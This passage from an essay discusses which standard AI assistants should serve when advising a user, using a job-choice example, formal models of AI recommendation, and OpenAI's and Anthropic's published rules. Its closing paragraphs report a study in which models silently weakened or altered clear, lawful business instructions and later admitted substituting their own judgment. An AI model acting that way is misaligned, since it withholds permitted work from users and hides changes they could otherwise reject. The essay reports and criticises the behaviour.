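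They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys a number of orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot infers that the model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Similarly, if no weighting of salary, hours and prestige explains the jobs that Ana has turned down, an assistant should consider whether its list is incomplete before it doubts her judgment. This works only if her choices mostly reflect what she values, so it also relies on an assumption about her mistakes.

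In a more recent model of advice, *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an AI that recommends one option from any list but may misunderstand the list. Someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might get one from a political science journal, because the AI has a broader idea of what economics is. Kops and Tsakas work out when an observer can tell from the recommendations how the AI ranks the options, and often the observer can't. In one example, a person prefers x to y and y to z. An observer can tell from the AI's recommendations that it also ranks x above y, but not where it ranks z. The AI could have the same ranking as the person, or it could rank z first.

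Kops and Tsakas prove that the ranking can be recovered if the AI correctly understands which lists are contained in which others, even when it mislabels the options themselves. An observer can then compare the AI's ranking with the person's. But the model assumes that the person is rational and already has a strict ranking. Ana, who would take job A 80% of the time, has no ranking that fits all her choices, and she might form a new ranking after talking to the assistant.

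These models reasonably start from a fixed standard, because they are meant to study how a machine should act when it is unsure what that standard is. Their results are misleading only when someone cites them as evidence that people like Ana would be better off if an AI overruled them. The results show that if there is a correct answer, and the machine is more likely to find it than she is, deferring to her makes the correct choice less likely.

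### The standards in AI developers' rules

AI companies have to choose a standard, because their models have to respond to users. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec adopts something close to idealized preferences, but only as a guide to what the model should raise with the user. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, for example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or realize that a harder choice better fits their deeper commitments. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

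The Spec excludes immediate approval as a target, though it is the form of reported satisfaction that developers can measure most easily. One of the Spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. So the score of +0.16 on idealized preferences would be a reason for the assistant to ask Ana whether she has thought about what job B could lead to, but neither that score nor a much higher one would be a reason to accept job B for her.

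The difficult part is deciding when to raise something and how hard to press. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An assistant that raises only the considerations in favor of job B would technically follow the rule while steering Ana toward its own choice.

In its constitution, Anthropic draws on several standards. It tells Claude to pay attention to what users ask for, the goals behind the request, and the unstated standards they would expect a response to meet. It also asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. These correspond roughly, in that order, to instructions, idealized preferences, predicted choice, human authority and a welfare measure. The constitution also includes reported satisfaction, since Anthropic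 wants people to come away from Claude "feeling better off".

The constitution doesn't say how much each of these should count and leaves Claude to balance them, but it gives some guidance on particular conflicts. It accepts reliance on Claude that users "would endorse on reflection", so the test for dependence is their idealized preferences. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. On well-being, the constitution warns Claude against imposing its own idea of what is good for people, and suggests that it draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. That standard comes partly from outside the user, so it may differ from Ana's.

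For an action like accepting a job, the two companies' rules have much the same effect. Anthropic says that users probably want their code to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Anthropic also says that Claude should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Ana's career falls within her own purview, so Claude could tell her that it favors job B and why, but the decision would be hers.

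Models don't always behave this way. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed the request without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, it admitted in about three-quarters of them that it had substituted its own judgment.

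Business documents differ from personal decisions because they often affect other people. Claude may have softened a staffing policy for the sake of the employees, whose interests Anthropic also wants it to consider. Concern for them could be a good reason to object to the instruction. But a user who doesn't know about a change can't reject it, so a silent change takes the decision away from the user even when the new version is better.
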